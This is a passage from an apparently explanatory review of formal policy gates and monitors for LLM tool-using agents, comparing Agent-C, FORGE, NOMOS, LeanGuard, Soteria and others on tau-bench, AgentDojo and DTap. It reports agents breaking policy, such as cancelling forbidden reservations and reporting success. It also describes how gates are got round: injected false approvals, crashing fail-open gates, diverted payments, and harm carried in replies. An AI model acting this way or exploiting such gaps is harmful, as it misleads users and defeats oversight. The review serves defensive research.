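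| System | Who writes the rules | What history they can use | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-C | people, though a language model can draft them | all earlier calls, inputs and outputs, plus database values | a permitted call never puts the run beyond compliance (proved on paper) |
| FORGE | people, or a language model whose translation people validate | a graph of which messages, calls and results may have influenced which, across several agents | a denied action never runs, provided that FORGE sees every action and records events faithfully |
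| NOMOS | a language model, using conditions that people defined | facts from tool results and the user's own messages | none overall, but automatic checks remove several kinds of rule that can't work |
| LeanGuard | a language model drafts, people correct | a log of earlier events, which a rule can restrict to one user or one order | the program's decisions match the formal meaning of the policy (checked by computer) |
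| Soteria | a language model drafts, people correct | all earlier calls, including which results supplied which inputs | every path through a fully verified plan meets the rules |

All five teams used τ-bench or its successor τ²-bench, in which a language model plays a customer of an airline or a shop and the agent has to follow a written policy. The table gives results without and with each gate:

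| System | Domain and agent model | Violations | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-C, Kamath and colleagues | retail, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7% of tasks → 0 | 76.5% → 80.5% |
| Agent-C | airline, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30% of tasks → 0 | 42.0% → 43.5% |
| Agent-C | retail, Qwen3-32B | 62% of tasks → 0 | 25.5% → 53.3% |
| FORGE, Palumbo and colleagues | airline, average of three models | – | 74.7% → 81.5% |
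| FORGE | retail, average of three models | – | 86.3% → 87.4% |
| NOMOS, Yu and colleagues | airline, gemma-4-26B | 66.3% of changes → 2.6% | 39.2% → 47.6% |
| NOMOS | retail, gemma-4-26B | 30.8% of changes → 6.9% | 52.4% → 50.2% |
| LeanGuard, Sankar and colleagues | three domains, five Qwen models | at least 33 calls → 0 | 72.7% → 70.9% |
| Soteria, He and colleagues | airline, Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 → 0 | 52.0% → 88.0% |
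| Soteria | retail, Claude Opus 4.6 | 17 → 0 | 46.5% → 90.4% |

The rows aren't a ranking, because Agent-C and Soteria count a task as a success only if the agent also broke no rule, while the others use the benchmark's own score. The models' scores without a gate also differ. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 88.4% of the retail tasks in Palumbo and colleagues' tests, while the newer Opus 4.6 solved only 53.5% in tests by He and colleagues, who set their models to low reasoning effort where they could. Part of Soteria's large gain may therefore come from giving a plan to a model with limited reasoning.

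The zeros for LeanGuard and Soteria also mean less than they seem to, because both teams counted violations of the rules that their own gate enforces, and a working gate scores zero on that almost by definition. Yu and colleagues used a much better test for NOMOS, a separate set of hand-written rules, and found violations in 6.9% of the changes that the retail agent made. More than half of these broke two clauses that the extracted rules did not include.

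Soteria uses plans to handle duties that a monitor can't enforce by halting the agent. One of its benchmarks requires the agent to read a file back after writing it. The verifier checks that every path to success in the plan includes this step, and Soteria checks again for unmet duties when the agent finishes. The agent must therefore read the file before finishing rather than eventually, which is a safety property, but an agent that never finishes can still leave the file unread.

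The agent doesn't always follow its plan, so the monitor is still essential. In a test on the airline tasks, GPT-5.4-mini had 13 violations with unverified plans and 12 with verified plans built from reusable parts. Adding the monitor reduced the number to zero. Planning also adds expense, and with that model the average airline task cost four times as much with Soteria as without it.

### How blocking can raise task success

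A gate that only blocks actions can increase the number of tasks an agent completes. In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) tested four short hand-written checks on τ²-bench's airline tasks. The checks inspect a proposed call and the database before any change. With them, GPT-4o-mini's success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0%. A second run with three times as many trials gave nearly the same gain, from 30.8% to 43.1%. GPT-5.2 improved from 61.2% to 71.6%, though nobody has repeated that result.

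The effect depends on which rules the benchmark's tools already enforce. The airline's cancellation tool cancels any existing reservation, including those the policy forbids the agent to cancel. When the agent cancels one of these, it gets no error message and reports success, but the database is now wrong and the task has failed. Such silent errors made up 78% of the failures that Reddy and colleagues observed. If a gate blocks the cancellation, the agent gets a reason and can still act correctly. In the retail domain, where the tools already block many forbidden changes, gates made little difference.

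Almost all of the gain came from one of the four gates, which checks whether a reservation is eligible for cancellation. It blocked 161 calls, all correctly. Another gate was right only 5% of the time, which shows the need to measure each rule separately.

Reddy and colleagues designed each gate to let a call through if the gate itself crashes. That is reasonable when the aim is to complete more tasks, but an attacker who can crash the gate can then do anything it was supposed to prevent. LeanGuard instead denies a call if any fact it needs is missing or malformed.

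The message an agent receives after a denial also matters. When LeanGuard returned only a notice that the call had not run, success fell from 72.7% to 68.9%. When it also returned the broken rule and a hint, success was 70.9%, which is not significantly different from the rate with no gate. Sankar and colleagues also wrote a program that searches for a permitted alternative close to the denied call, such as a refund to the original payment method. It found one, with a proof that the policy allows it, for 88 of 252 calls that LeanGuard had denied because of a wrong value. They tested the program on recorded runs, so agents haven't yet received these corrections.

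Gates can block ordinary work that resembles an attack. On another benchmark, DTap, LeanGuard used a policy that let agents read data but not change it. The success rate of direct attacks fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, but the share of ordinary tasks the agents completed also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%. In the telecom part of the benchmark, where tasks rarely require changes, agents still completed about 75% of ordinary tasks, the same as without LeanGuard, while the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%.

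### Errors in turning policy into rules

A gate that works correctly will still enforce a wrong rule, and mistakes are easy to make when translating a prose policy into exact rules. Yu and colleagues used a language model to extract 79 candidate rules from the airline policy and 53 from the retail policy. Of these, 37% of the airline rules and 13% of the retail rules could not have worked as written. The sentence "authenticate the user before any action" became a rule that blocked every tool until the user was authenticated, including the two tools that perform authentication, so the agent could never have helped anyone. Another candidate rule required the customer's confirmation before the agent could look up a flight. A much stronger model made some of the same kinds of mistake.

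NOMOS finds these defects by comparing each rule with the list of tools and their inputs. It then removes duplicates and rules that the model extracted only occasionally, which left 10 airline rules and 5 retail rules. As with the completeness checks on hand-written rules, passing these checks doesn't show that a rule is right. Two rules that both pass can still block each other's tools.

A rule can also run without error but enforce the opposite of the policy. A telecom company's policy required the agent to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment, but the extracted rule forbade payment requests while a bill was overdue. The list of tools doesn't reveal this mistake, so Yu and colleagues replayed the rules over recorded conversations in which an agent without a gate had succeeded. The replay exposed the mistake because the rule would have blocked 47 of 49 payment requests.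 This method can't detect a rule that is too permissive, because such a rule blocks nothing.

Formal checks after translation have the same limit. In *ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026), a language model drafts rules and a solver searches for any situation in which they would break a stated security requirement. This can find gaps and contradictions before anyone uses the rules, but people still have to think of the requirement. For example, NOMOS's banking rules allow payments to anyone the account holder has paid before. In 8 of 288 attacked runs, the agent diverted an injected payment to one of those people, and the gate followed the rules and let it through.

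### Harm from permitted calls

A limit of £500 per transfer doesn't stop an agent from making ten transfers of £500. The designers need a rule about the day's total to prevent that, and rules about which calls may follow which others to prevent leaks like the office agent's.

FORGE can express rules about such combinations. One policy marks an event as tainted if it comes from an untrusted source or depends on a tainted event, and marks secrets in the same way. It blocks any external email that carries both marks. If an agent reads a vendor's document and then a confidential file, the policy allows both reads but blocks an email to an outside address.

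A monitor cannot easily tell what an email depends on. Strictly, the email reveals a secret only if the agent would have written something different had the secret been different, but the monitor observes only the run that happened. FORGE therefore assumes that each message from the model depends on everything in its context. This is safe but crude, because one untrusted page then taints everything the agent does afterwards.

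Palumbo and colleagues measured how much enforcing policies with FORGE reduced a GPT-4o agent's task completion on AgentDojo. Without FORGE, 14.1% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 83.7% of ordinary tasks. Under a strict policy against consequential actions after untrusted input, 0.6% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 33.2% of tasks. Under a finer policy, based on whether the user requested the action and where its target came from, 0.9% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 62.5% of tasks.

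*ToolGuardian* also has rules for combinations, such as access to sensitive data followed by network access. Ravindran and Deochake (2026) tested it on 20 scenarios, and it classified all of them correctly. Its performance dropped substantially when they removed the combination rules. Twenty scenarios is a small test, and such rules cover only the combinations that somebody thought of.

A gate on tool calls does not check what the agent says to the user. A medical agent that ignores an allergy in its advice does harm without calling any tool. On DTap's customer-service and travel tasks, attacks that aimed to cause harm through the reply still succeeded 30.2% of the time with LeanGuard and 41.0% without it.

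### Which facts a gate can trust

A rule that requires the user's approval does not work if the agent can supply the approval itself. An injected instruction may tell the agent that the user has already agreed, and the agent may repeat the claim without detecting that it is false. NOMOS therefore accepts facts only from tool results and the user's own messages. It also requires a new confirmation for each attempt. LeanGuard ties each confirmation to the exact action and its details.

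Something still has to decide whether the customer's "sounds good" was a confirmation. In Sankar and colleagues' tests, a separate call to a language model made that decision, and it sometimes produced incorrect evidence. ActGov also uses a language model to answer narrow questions, such as whether a value came from an untrusted source, and then applies fixed rules to the answers. Zhang and colleagues argue that this is less error-prone than asking a model to make the whole decision. But if an attacker can mislead the model about one of these facts, the gate may permit the attack even though it follows its verified rules exactly.

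The recordings that researchers use to test such rules often lack the facts the rules need. Kekatos and colleagues found that the missing approvals in AgentDojo are typical. The three benchmarks they examined rarely record approvals and never record the time of an action. Without that information, the researchers' general rules do no better than a simple list of keywords. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, the general rules flagged 97.4% of successful attacks but also 79.2% of harmless runs. Kekatos and colleagues propose a standard record with twelve fields. Until benchmarks adopt something similar, nobody can use their recordings to test a rule such as "approval is valid for one hour".
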